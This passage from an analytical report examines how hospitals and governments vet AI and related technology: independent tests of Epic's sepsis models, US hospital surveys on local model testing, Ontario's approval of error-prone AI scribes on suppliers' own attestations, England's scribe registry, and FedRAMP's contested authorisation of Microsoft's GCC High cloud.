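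Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests of the second version, and this time the independent results were close to the company's. However, staff in the independent test could see the alerts, which might have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate, but the effect was probably small because sepsis rates did not rise after the new version went live. A more serious problem for some hospitals is that the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. They did not study whether fewer patients died.

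A better model doesn't account for all of the difference between the new AUCs and the 0.63 from 2021, because the two studies tested different groups of patients. The 2021 study covered people admitted to hospital, while the 2026 study included everyone seen in the emergency department, many of whom went home within hours. A model can easily score a healthy 30-year-old with a sprained ankle below a patient with sepsis, and the more such healthy people a test includes, the higher the AUC.

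*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, before the group decided whether to use it. The model was trained on about 250,000 of the group's encounters and then run in 2024 on 198,494 new ones, with its scores hidden from clinicians. Under the definition of sepsis that Epic used for training, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Under two other standard definitions, the overall AUC was 0.85 and 0.94. At one reasonable threshold, the model found 82% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each case found.

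The way testers count scores also affects the result. They usually take each patient's highest score before sepsis began and check whether it passed the threshold. But a patient who stays for a week receives hundreds of scores, and a nurse has to act on the latest one without knowing whether it will be the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medical Center in Boston both ways. The AUC was 0.86 when calculated per patient and 0.62 when calculated per individual score, and positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%.

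Local training also limits how far one hospital's results apply to another, because it gives each hospital a slightly different model. The threshold that found 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied Emory's could miss many cases. All four sites trained the model before using it, so their results do not apply to a hospital that skips that step.

### Epic's other models

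Epic's record on its other products is a poor guide to how well any one product performs. Patel and colleagues searched for external validations of Epic's prediction tools published in journals between 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies that met their criteria, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The table compares their pooled results with Epic's own figures for the five tools that had more than one study.

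| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in external studies | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths, was almost exactly right on average, but its figure for the end-of-life index was far too high. A hospital that checked the first and then trusted the second would have been misled, and one that rejected all of Epic's models after the sepsis study would have missed a tool that performed as described. Results also varied a lot between studies. The deterioration index scored 0.63 in one study of COVID-19 patients, and some studies covered only specific groups, such as cancer patients.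 Hospitals may also be less likely to publish disappointing results, in which case the true averages would be lower.

Epic correctly replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. It also pointed to the four-site test of the new sepsis model and said it already advised customers to validate and adapt its tools locally.

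### Whether customers lost trust

Hospitals kept using Epic's sepsis models. Epic had 170 customers for the first version in 2021. By May 2025, it counted 125 organisations on the first version and 78 on the second, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August 2025, the second version had reached 95 organisations with 731 hospitals. More than 100 organisations still ran the first version, four years after the Michigan test and about three years after Epic had released a better model.

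These counts do not show that customers still trusted the model. A hospital can leave a free tool running because nobody has time to replace it, and switching to the second version takes work, since Epic advises customers to train it on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters. Staff at several large health systems told STAT in 2021 that the first version often failed to identify sepsis in advance, but their employers were using it. Other hospitals switched it off, or their doctors learned to ignore the alerts.

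The spread of the second version is better evidence that trust in Epic survived. All 731 hospitals had it before anyone published an independent test covering several health systems. Some may have run good local tests first, as Mass General Brigham did, and Epic had rebuilt the model, which gave hospitals a reason to try it again. But the first version's failure does not seem to have persuaded hospitals in general to wait for outside evidence on the second.

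In May 2026, STAT reported that performance alone does not decide which sepsis model hospitals adopt. By then, hospitals had several alternatives to Epic's model, including one from the start-up Bayesian Health that the FDA had just cleared. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that another rival, Sepsis Watch, achieved AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four community hospital sites. Wong and colleagues judged the new Epic model generally less accurate than Sepsis Watch and two others. However, sepsis seems easier to predict at community hospitals than at large referral centres, so differences between patients may explain part of the gap. A hospital that chooses Epic's free, built-in model may be giving up some accuracy to avoid another contract and piece of software. That can be a sensible choice if the hospital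 has measured the loss in accuracy.

### How many hospitals test their models

The best national figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association sends each year to the chief executives of US hospitals, to be answered by whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology. Analysts weight the replies to account for hospitals that did not respond. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) used the 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and that 79% of those used models from their EHR supplier. Among hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

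A federal analysis of the 2023 and 2024 surveys gives higher numbers, mainly because it counts differently. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) separates hospitals that had tested most or all of their models from those that had tested only some or a few. In 2023, 80% of hospitals had tested at least one model for accuracy, but only 63% had tested most or all of them, and the lower figure is close to Nong's. Between 2023 and 2024, the share that had tested most or all of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. In 2024, 58% monitored most or all of their models after putting them into use.

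Testing is common and increasing, but its quality is hard to judge. A hospital could answer yes after a full study like Michigan's or after a brief look at a month of alerts. In 2024, 15% of hospitals with predictive AI did not know whether they had tested it for accuracy, even though the survey went to the best-informed person at each hospital. Only 51% of hospitals responded that year. Those with better-run technology departments may have been more likely to reply, and weighting by size or location would not correct for that.

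The same 2024 survey also asked about generative AI, which writes text such as draft messages to patients. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed 2,174 responses and found that 31.5% of hospitals already used it within the EHR and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Among Epic's customers, 49% already used it, compared with 16% of customers of Oracle, another large supplier. After adjustment for size, finances and other differences, Epic's customers were still 22 percentage points more likely than Oracle's to be using it or planning to within a year.

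Adoption was less simply related to hospitals' experience of testing predictive models. Among hospitals that routinely did none of the three kinds of evaluation, 28% already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that routinely did one kind and 40% of those that did all three. Another 40% of this last group planned to start within a year. Perhaps the most careful hospitals take longer to start. Everson and colleagues concluded that a hospital's EHR supplier and resources may influence adoption more than its ability to test.

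Hospitals' use of generative AI has since grown quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey used it, within the EHR or outside it. Epic's customers were again about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted it. But 85% of the hospitals with generative AI used tools from outside companies, while 61% used tools from their EHR supplier. For predictive AI, the EHR supplier was the most common source. Hospitals are evidently willing to use other suppliers when a tool depends less on detailed patient records.

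### Why models go untested

A hospital may not test a model because it trusts the supplier, or because it lacks the analysts, money or data access to do so. None of these survey analyses reports hospitals' reasons, so the evidence for the role of trust is indirect.

Several findings suggest that resources strongly affect whether hospitals test models locally. Nong and colleagues found more local testing at hospitals with high operating margins, at those belonging to larger systems, and at those that built their own models. The last finding could reflect either trust or resources, because a hospital that builds its own model has no supplier's word to rely on and also employs people with the skills to build and test one.

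Chang and colleagues found that customers of the market-leading EHR supplier were more likely than other hospitals to report testing their models for accuracy and bias. This counts against trust in a famous supplier as the main reason hospitals don't test, although it may partly reflect the fact that Epic has many large, well-funded customers. Trust could still influence which models a hospital tests. In 2024, 11% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested only some or a few of their models for accuracy. These hospitals were able to run tests, so they either lacked the time to test the rest or thought the rest did not need it.

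Epic's existing customers already had the scores in their own databases, so access was not their main obstacle. In the later Michigan study, the researchers only had to extract and analyse them. Outsiders could not see the scores or Epic's documents. Stanford's *Flying in the Dark* compared commonly used prediction models with professional reporting guidelines and found that public documentation is a wider problem.

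None of the published tests reports its cost. At a large academic centre, most of it would have been the time of a few analysts and clinicians. A small hospital may have no analysts, but it would not have needed 38,000 hospitalisations to discover that the first version worked badly. If it admitted 2,000 patients a year and 7% developed sepsis, it would have 140 cases. If the model flagged a third of them, as at Michigan, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, small enough to show that the model misses most cases. Training the second version would be harder. Even with 10,000 emergency visits a year as well as its admissions, the hospital would need about three years of records to reach the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends.

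## AI note-taking software for doctors in Ontario

Hospitals that ran Epic's sepsis model could have tested it on records they already held. Family doctors rarely have the staff to test software, and in Ontario a public agency offered to vet AI scribes for them. An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it and uses a language model to condense the transcript into a medical note. Many scribes also draft referral letters and instructions for the patient. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before it goes into the patient's record, because a scribe can get the name of a drug wrong, leave out something the patient said or add something nobody said.

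In a 2023 survey cited in OntarioMD's *AI scribes*, family doctors reported spending an average of 19 hours a week on administrative tasks. OntarioMD, a subsidiary of Ontario's medical association, then led a study of 150 primary care providers, in which family doctors said that AI scribes cut their time on paperwork by 70% to 90%. These estimates are encouraging evidence about scribes in general, but they don't show how accurate a particular product's notes are.

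The health ministry asked Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, to draw up a list of approved suppliers. The list took effect in April 2025 with 20 suppliers. Doctors, clinics and other health providers can buy from these suppliers at a discount, but they can also buy from anyone else.

The province's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, later examined how the agency had chosen the 20. Her report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026), describes a two-stage process. Suppliers first declared that their products met mandatory requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Evaluators then scored the suppliers that had made these declarations.

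### Points for being local

A bidder could earn up to 530 points and needed 371, or 70%, for approval. The table gives the maximum for each criterion and the average score of the 20 approved suppliers.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
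| Format of notes, including several speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 |
| Outside security audit | 20 | 7 |
| Risk and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A supplier's presence in Ontario made up 30% of the total score, accuracy 4% and controls against bias 2%. A supplier could earn more points for accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes than for perfect accuracy and perfect controls against bias combined.

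No criterion had a minimum score, so a bidder could score zero for security controls, the outside audit, the risk and privacy assessments, accuracy and bias, losing 123 points (63 + 20 + 10 + 20 + 10), and still reach 407, well above the pass mark. Approved suppliers did better than this on average, but the averages don't show the lowest scores.

A bidder with no presence in Ontario could earn at most 530 − 159 = 371 points. That was the pass mark, so such a bidder would have needed full marks on every other criterion. The average approved supplier earned 269 points on those criteria and needed another 102 for local presence to pass. Yet OntarioMD's *June 2025 eTips Newsletter* (2025) told doctors that a supplier's location "was not a requirement". This was true only in the sense that Supply Ontario did not disqualify foreign companies.

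There are reasons to prefer a local supplier. In its profile in Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* listings, SinaAI argues that being in Ontario lets it keep data in Canada and offer support from people who know the health system. But Supply Ontario already scored data location under privacy, and a Toronto head office does not make notes more accurate. The local criterion also covered a supplier's experience in the province. That experience is a form of track record, but the Auditor General did not report how many of the 159 points were for it.

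### Two recordings

The accuracy score came from one exercise, in which Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings of medical visits. The bidders ran the recordings through their own systems, out of the evaluators' sight, and sent back the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and from Ontario Health, the provincial health agency, then judged the notes.

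All 20 approved suppliers had submitted notes with errors. Notes from nine systems contained things that nobody in the recordings had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test. Some notes included the phrase "no masses found", which could lead another doctor to believe that someone had checked for masses. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key mental health details in at least one of the two notes, and six missed them in both.

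These results don't give an error rate for ordinary visits. All the systems processed the same recordings, so one difficult drug name could have caused errors in 12 of them. But Supply Ontario approved the products even though the evaluators had recorded serious errors.

Two clean notes would have proved very little. A system that makes errors in 78% of its notes will produce two clean ones about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05), so at the usual 95% confidence level, two clean notes are compatible with any error rate up to 78%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 clean notes in a row.

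Because suppliers worked offline, they could also have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. The Auditor General raised this possibility but did not report that anyone had done it. If a system makes errors in half its notes, and the errors vary from one attempt to the next, it has a 25% chance of producing error-free notes for both recordings on the first attempt. That chance rises to 94% if the supplier can choose the best of five attempts for each recording. Given how many errors the submitted notes contained, most suppliers probably either sent their first attempt or did not check the results carefully.

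A much better test was feasible. Evaluators could have run the same 60 recordings through each of the 20 suppliers' software themselves, instead of relying on the suppliers. This would have produced 1,200 notes, and if a clinician needed ten minutes to check each one, checking them all would have taken 200 hours. Making the 60 recordings would have been an additional expense.

### Declarations in place of documents

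Supply Ontario asked bidders for security documents or a date by which they could provide them. Eleven of the 20 approved suppliers submitted no outside security audit or certification, and five submitted no assessments of security threats and privacy risks. All of them declared that they had the necessary documents. Supply Ontario also took suppliers' word that they kept patient data in Canada. It asked them to describe their controls for bias but did not ask for test results, although software that transcribes some accents less accurately could write worse notes for those patients.

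When a supplier did submit an outside audit, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it listed any exceptions, but not whether it covered risks specific to AI.

But the agency's web page for buyers, *Tender-20123*, states that suppliers "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". The two accounts may be compatible if a promise to provide a certificate later was enough, but a doctor reading the page would assume that every supplier already had one.

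These declarations were attestations by the companies themselves. Many of the companies were little known, so they had less to lose from a false attestation than a famous developer would.

The auditors found a similar problem in another purchase, a service that will use facial recognition to verify people's identities online. The responsible ministry did have the supplier's test reports, but it had not challenged one that covered only 214 people, a group described in the report as "too small".

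### Whether a doctor's review is enough

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, rejected the criticism of the scribes. He said that the errors had arisen only in testing and that medical practitioners always review the notes before making a decision, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. He added that doctors using scribes were saving an average of five to seven hours a week. Spence said her own doctor had recently used one during her visit.

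Crawford was right that the auditors counted errors in test notes, not in patients' records. But Supply Ontario then approved the systems that made those errors. Finding faults in a test protects patients only if the buyer rejects the product or has the faults fixed.

Some doctors also thought the audit unfair. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, said that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had become much more accurate since (Glauser, 2026, *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*). Li is probably right about the improvement, and that is a good reason to test the products again, especially as the list runs until April 2028. But it doesn't show how accurate any of them is now.

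Li also argued that doctors remain responsible for checking the note, as they always have been with dictation. Checking does catch errors. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician quoted in the same article, noticed that a scribe had recorded a patient who had two drinks a week as abstaining from alcohol. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug also has a fair chance of noticing that the note names the wrong one. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the note shows what is missing, and missing details were the most common fault in the test. Ontario also did not require scribes to make doctors confirm that they had read the note.

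Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026) argue in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy, and they advise patients to refuse the software. Their premise is right, but their advice needs more evidence than the Ontario test provides. Doctors also make mistakes in notes they write themselves, particularly at the end of a long day, and the auditors did not compare those notes with the scribes' notes. If scribes leave out less than tired doctors do, patients could benefit from them despite their errors.

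Supply Ontario accepted four of the five recommendations addressed to it and half of the other, which concerned scoring. It agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases but refused to give more weight to security, bias and accuracy, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave them enough. However, suppliers met the mandatory requirements in this case by declaring that they did, although such requirements can matter more than points because failing one ends the bid.

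The minimum scores are the more useful of the two changes. Even if accuracy had counted for 20% of the total instead of 4%, a bidder with a zero for accuracy could still have scored 80% and passed.

### England's self-certified registry

The Auditor General cited England as having stronger safeguards. In April 2025, NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, told hospitals and doctors to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Class I is the lowest-risk category. Under the rules in MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), only devices in Class IIa or above need certification by an outside body. The maker of a Class I device declares that its own product complies, so England was also relying on attestation.

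*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a November 2025 review of the British market, identified 118 scribes and found that suppliers explicitly claimed even Class I device status for only nine of them.

In July 2026, the MHRA announced that scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe and summarise a conversation for a clinician to review. Scribes that suggest diagnoses or order tests on their own still count as medical devices. A simple scribe also counts as one if its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis, even if the software is identical to one that needs no registration.

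NHS England also has a list of suppliers, which it opened in January 2026 with 19 companies and calls "self-certified". Suppliers must provide evidence that their product has brought benefits in the relevant NHS setting, but the notice inviting them to apply, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, accepted case studies as evidence. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns buyers that its staff carry out only "preliminary completion checks" and that it does not endorse any supplier on the list.

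English buyers therefore know that much of the checking falls to them. Under the guidance, each organisation should appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, audit the notes and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It should also confirm that the software works for people with different accents. Pilots may last no longer than four months. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS managers, adds that contracts should let buyers monitor performance when a supplier updates its model.

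Doing all this properly would amount to local evaluation. A large hospital can probably manage that, but a small practice would need help. NHS England's publicity was also less cautious than its guidance. *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), its announcement of the registry, described the technology as generating accurate transcriptions and summaries.

### Ontario's list after the audit

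In June 2026, Giancola and Vescera reported in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website* that the site for ADGScribe, a scribe from one of the approved suppliers, carried glowing reviews from two doctors who did not appear to exist. The reporters found neither name among the physicians registered in the provinces and territories they checked, and they found the same headshots elsewhere online under other names. The company did not respond to their questions. If the reviews were invented, they were an attempt to fake a reputation, and looking up the two names in public registers would have exposed it. A spokesperson for the health minister told the reporters that about 5,000 Ontario physicians were using scribes and that there were no known reports of harm to patients.

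The list had grown to 29 suppliers, still including ADGScribe, when Supply Ontario published a comparison of them on June 25, 2026. Every supplier has a tick for carrying out risk and privacy assessments with independent professionals, and another for transcribing accents accurately. Some suppliers may have produced the missing documents by then, but doctors cannot tell whether a tick stands for a document, a test result or a declaration. The agency had begun taking new applications before the audit came out, and its promise of minimum scores covers future purchases.

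Supply Ontario has made at least one change to existing contracts, which now require suppliers to provide an annual outside security audit. It has agreed only to "consider" live demonstrations, which a national programme run by the federally funded Canada Health Infoway has already used. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), the programme drew on Ontario's work, but its advisers also took part in testing and watched suppliers' live demonstrations. More than 10,000 clinicians registered within two weeks, so the extra checks do not seem to have deterred them. In a later evaluation, about 90% of clinicians rated the scribes as valuable to their practice, which again measures satisfaction, not accuracy.

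In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026), two family doctors who use scribes themselves point out that Supply Ontario is about to lead a larger purchase, a medical records system for primary care across the province. They consider the agency's reliance on suppliers' own statements a more serious finding than the errors in the notes. The Auditor General will check for changes two years and five years after the report.

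### From approval to recommendation

Developers' reputations seem to have had little influence on Supply Ontario's choices. The scoring had no separate category for a developer's size or standing, and most of the approved companies would be unfamiliar to anyone outside Canadian health care. Microsoft's scribe was on the list by June 2026, but under the name of a reseller, DLS Technology. Heidi Health said that thousands of Canadian clinicians used its product, yet at one point it was not on the list and was reassuring customers that they did not have to buy from listed suppliers. It may not have applied, and it has since joined. In place of validation, the agency relied mainly on suppliers' attestations, and the points for local presence helped companies with weak evidence to pass.

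Doctors saw neither the scores nor the faulty notes, and the organisations advising them praised the list. OntarioMD promised "high-quality, reliable products" and "pre-vetted vendors". Its chief medical officer called the list "a curated selection" in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025). In early 2026, the law firm Aird & Berlis wrote in *The Rise of AI Scribes* that the list offered "reassurance" that suppliers had passed rigorous government screening, though the firm also reminded doctors that they remained responsible for how they used the software.

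The official approval thus rested on a supplier's unchecked statement, but doctors could reasonably take it as evidence that someone had tested the product and found it reliable. The programme also offered discounts and free help with setting up the software, so the approval was not its only attraction. But a doctor who trusted the list was relying on the standing of public bodies, not on the reputation of the company that made the scribe.

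Doctors can still do some testing with little extra work, because they have to read every note anyway. A clinic that logged its corrections over 60 visits would miss any errors its doctors overlooked, but it would learn far more about its scribe than Supply Ontario could from two recordings.

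## Microsoft's government cloud, approved because agencies already used it

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a cloud service, not an AI system. US government departments and defence contractors use it for email, online meetings and other office work that involves sensitive information. It is included here because its approval is unusually well documented and because companies sell agencies AI products that run on such services. In September 2026, Microsoft's *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government* (Phillips, 2026) announced an AI tool on Azure Government, another of the company's clouds for agencies, for finding software flaws. An agency that buys such a tool also depends on whoever reviewed the cloud it runs on.

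That reviewer is usually the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), an office in the General Services Administration (GSA). Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted each cloud service separately. The Obama administration, which told agencies in 2011 to move to the cloud, created the programme so that one review could serve them all. On the route that GCC High took, the company hires an outside assessor, one agency evaluates the service and may start using it, and FedRAMP carries out the final review. A public website, the FedRAMP Marketplace, lists services that have passed and those still under review. Sharing one review saves a lot of duplicated work, but a mistake in that review affects every agency that relies on it.

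In March 2026, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of the GCC High review, based on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

### The Justice Department goes first

Some Justice Department officials worried about who might see court and law enforcement records in the cloud. The department's rules allowed only US citizens to help maintain its systems, unless it granted a waiver. Its technology specialists believed that GCC High could meet these needs. An outside assessor evaluated the service, and the department did its own evaluation using FedRAMP's standards. Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, approved it in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department.

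Her approval got GCC High listed on the Marketplace as "in process". The label meant only that FedRAMP had not finished its review, but ProPublica describes it as free advertising on a site that buyers consult. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval as a signal that the service met federal standards, and the rules let them deploy it during the review. The Pentagon required its contractors to use cloud services that met FedRAMP standards. Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting those standards and sold it to companies such as Boeing, which had Microsoft's assurance but no decision from FedRAMP.

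The first approval was weaker evidence than it looked. Around this time, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had authorised many services despite missing details. FedRAMP's staff began to examine new applications more closely.

### The missing diagrams

GCC High reached FedRAMP in April 2020. The reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show how data travel between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts them. A hacker can read any data intercepted on an unencrypted part of the route. Microsoft said that drawing diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where encryption took place. The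 reviewers supplied a template, but Microsoft's diagrams still lacked the detail they wanted.

John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the reviewers, told ProPublica that "there was always something missing because there was no standard". The lack of a standard may explain the first failed attempts, but it explains the later ones less well, because Microsoft had a template by then and former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which rest on decades-old code. If so, Microsoft may have been unable to produce the diagrams, and that should worry a buyer at least as much as a refusal would.

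In summer 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorised, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other officials. After a call with the White House, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, believed it would support him if he stood firm. That October he ended the GCC High review and told Microsoft that it would have to start again. His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions without learning whether all the data were encrypted. Those hours equal about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person, which is little for a product used across the government. The review failed because information was missing, not because it took too much work.

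Microsoft and the Justice Department objected at a meeting in December 2023. According to the minutes, Bergin said that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of the department and the outside assessor, even though FedRAMP was supposed to check those findings. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, backed him and criticised FedRAMP's work. Rogers also had reasons to want the matter closed. Without FedRAMP's approval, she would take the blame if hackers got into GCC High, and moving the department to another service would be expensive and difficult.

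### Authorised with a warning

Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in summer 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set the diagrams aside and tried to examine other evidence from Microsoft, but got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and the meeting software Teams. It found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly Microsoft fixed them. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

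According to the same summary, the team favoured approving the service anyway because a refusal would affect "multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". The team considered it a "better value" to authorise the service with conditions for continued oversight. FedRAMP authorised the service on December 26, 2024, and attached a report in which it listed the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

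FedRAMP was also under pressure to finish reviews. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and by December clearing the backlog was its overriding priority, according to its later account (FedRAMP, 2025). Its board had agreed that final reviews should focus on whether agencies had the information to judge risks for themselves, rather than on eliminating every risk. GCC High did not meet even this narrower standard. The team had written that the gaps in Microsoft's documents "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions".

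The reasonable arguments for the decision support letting existing users stay, but not giving new customers the same assurance. Agencies would probably have kept using GCC High whatever FedRAMP decided, and the conditions gave FedRAMP some leverage over Microsoft. The Justice Department also thought the cloud was better than the old government-run data centres. But a new customer who saw only that the service was authorised would not know that the reviewers had been unable to vouch for it.

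In 2025, after the approval, Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain its government clouds, including GCC High. The security plan Microsoft gave the department did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft, which has since ended the practice, says it told department officials about them before 2020. Either way, the department's evaluation had not ensured that the service complied with the department's citizenship rule. ProPublica does not report that anyone has broken into GCC High, and the reviewers' inability to establish its security does not show that it was insecure.

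### Assessors paid by the company they assess

The outside assessors are supposed to be independent, but the company under review chooses and pays them. An assessor that reports serious problems may lose a client. FedRAMP recognised this risk and encouraged assessors to tell its staff confidentially about problems they were unwilling to put in their official reports.

A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 two assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and its replacement Kratos, admitted that it was difficult or impossible to get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP later decided that Kratos was not pushing Microsoft hard enough and put it on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation.

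Kratos stands by its assessment and recommendation of GCC High and "absolutely refutes" the suggestion that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It said Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. It also said it has frank conversations with all its customers, worked with FedRAMP at length during the review, and does not regard those discussions as a back channel. It disagreed with the corrective action plan but gave some of its assessors extra training. Coalfire declined to answer questions.

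The account of what the assessors said in private comes from one unnamed person, and Kratos disputes it. The arrangement was weak even if that account is wrong, because FedRAMP would not have needed confidential reports if it had trusted assessors to put everything in the official ones. An agency that received only the official report could not know what the assessor had left out.

### Microsoft's and the GSA's replies

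Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, fixed problems where possible and always responded to requests. It acknowledged difficulty with the diagrams but said that it had found other ways to share the information and that the lack of a standard had caused confusion. It said that it was unaware of any back channel and saw no need for one, and that FedRAMP had never sent it the team's finding about a lack of confidence. It said that its systems are complex because it serves millions of customers while modernising, and that redesigning them for security has been a company-wide priority since 2023. Microsoft says that it has met the conditions of the authorisation and will keep working with FedRAMP.

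Microsoft also denied that its hiring of Rogers in 2025 was connected to her decisions at the Justice Department. Rogers stands by her evaluation and says FedRAMP wrongly dismissed the department's work. Microsoft later hired Lisa Monaco, a former deputy attorney general. The company said that both hires followed the ethics rules and that Monaco does no work on federal contracts.

In *Built on Trust*, a public response, Microsoft's Lorimer (2026) calls the reporting "flawed" and the review comprehensive and exhaustive. He argues that long exchanges with reviewers are normal for a large service, as are authorisations that include a plan for fixing remaining problems. He adds that the service is continuously monitored and audited annually, that agencies make the final decision to accept risk, and that their chief information officers can obtain the full security file from FedRAMP. These are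 fair points about the process in general, and ProPublica agrees that conditions are common. But Lorimer does not address the team's finding or its reason for approval. He cites the reviews by the Justice Department, the assessors and FedRAMP as grounds for confidence in the product, although FedRAMP's reviewers had not been confident in it.

The GSA said FedRAMP has reformed significantly since 2020 and strengthened its oversight. In its view, the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. It said paying assessors in this way creates no inherent conflict of interest for professionals who meet ethical and contractual standards, and that an assessor with concerns should state them in a formal finding. When the GSA has credible evidence that a supplier made false statements, it refers that evidence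 to investigators. It did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High itself, and the Justice Department declined to comment.

### Reputation, use and the cost of leaving

The harm of withdrawing GCC High from agencies that already used it is the best-documented reason for FedRAMP's approval, because the reviewers wrote it down. Other agencies seem to have treated the Justice Department's approval as evidence of quality, as buyers do when they copy earlier buyers. FedRAMP's reviewers did not, because they had examined the service and thought poorly of it. For them, the number of users indicated how much harm a refusal would do.

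The harm that a refusal would cause grew during the review. In April 2020, a refusal would have disrupted mainly the Justice Department. By late 2024, it would have affected several agencies and many defence contractors. Because agencies could use the service while FedRAMP reviewed it, each month without the missing documents made approval harder to refuse, even if Microsoft did not delay on purpose. Bergin complained to a Justice Department official that the delay was hurting sales, although a formal refusal would have hurt them more.

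The evidence that reputation mattered is weaker. ProPublica found "a remarkable deference to Microsoft", and FedRAMP let the company fail to meet its requests for three years before ending the review. But the reviewers distrusted the product, and two major attacks involving Microsoft software had damaged the company's reputation for security. Microsoft's size and its ally at the Justice Department could explain the deference even if nobody thought GCC High was good. Reputation may have mattered more when the department first chose the service, but ProPublica's source there did not say why the specialists believed it was suitable.

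### AI services since 2025

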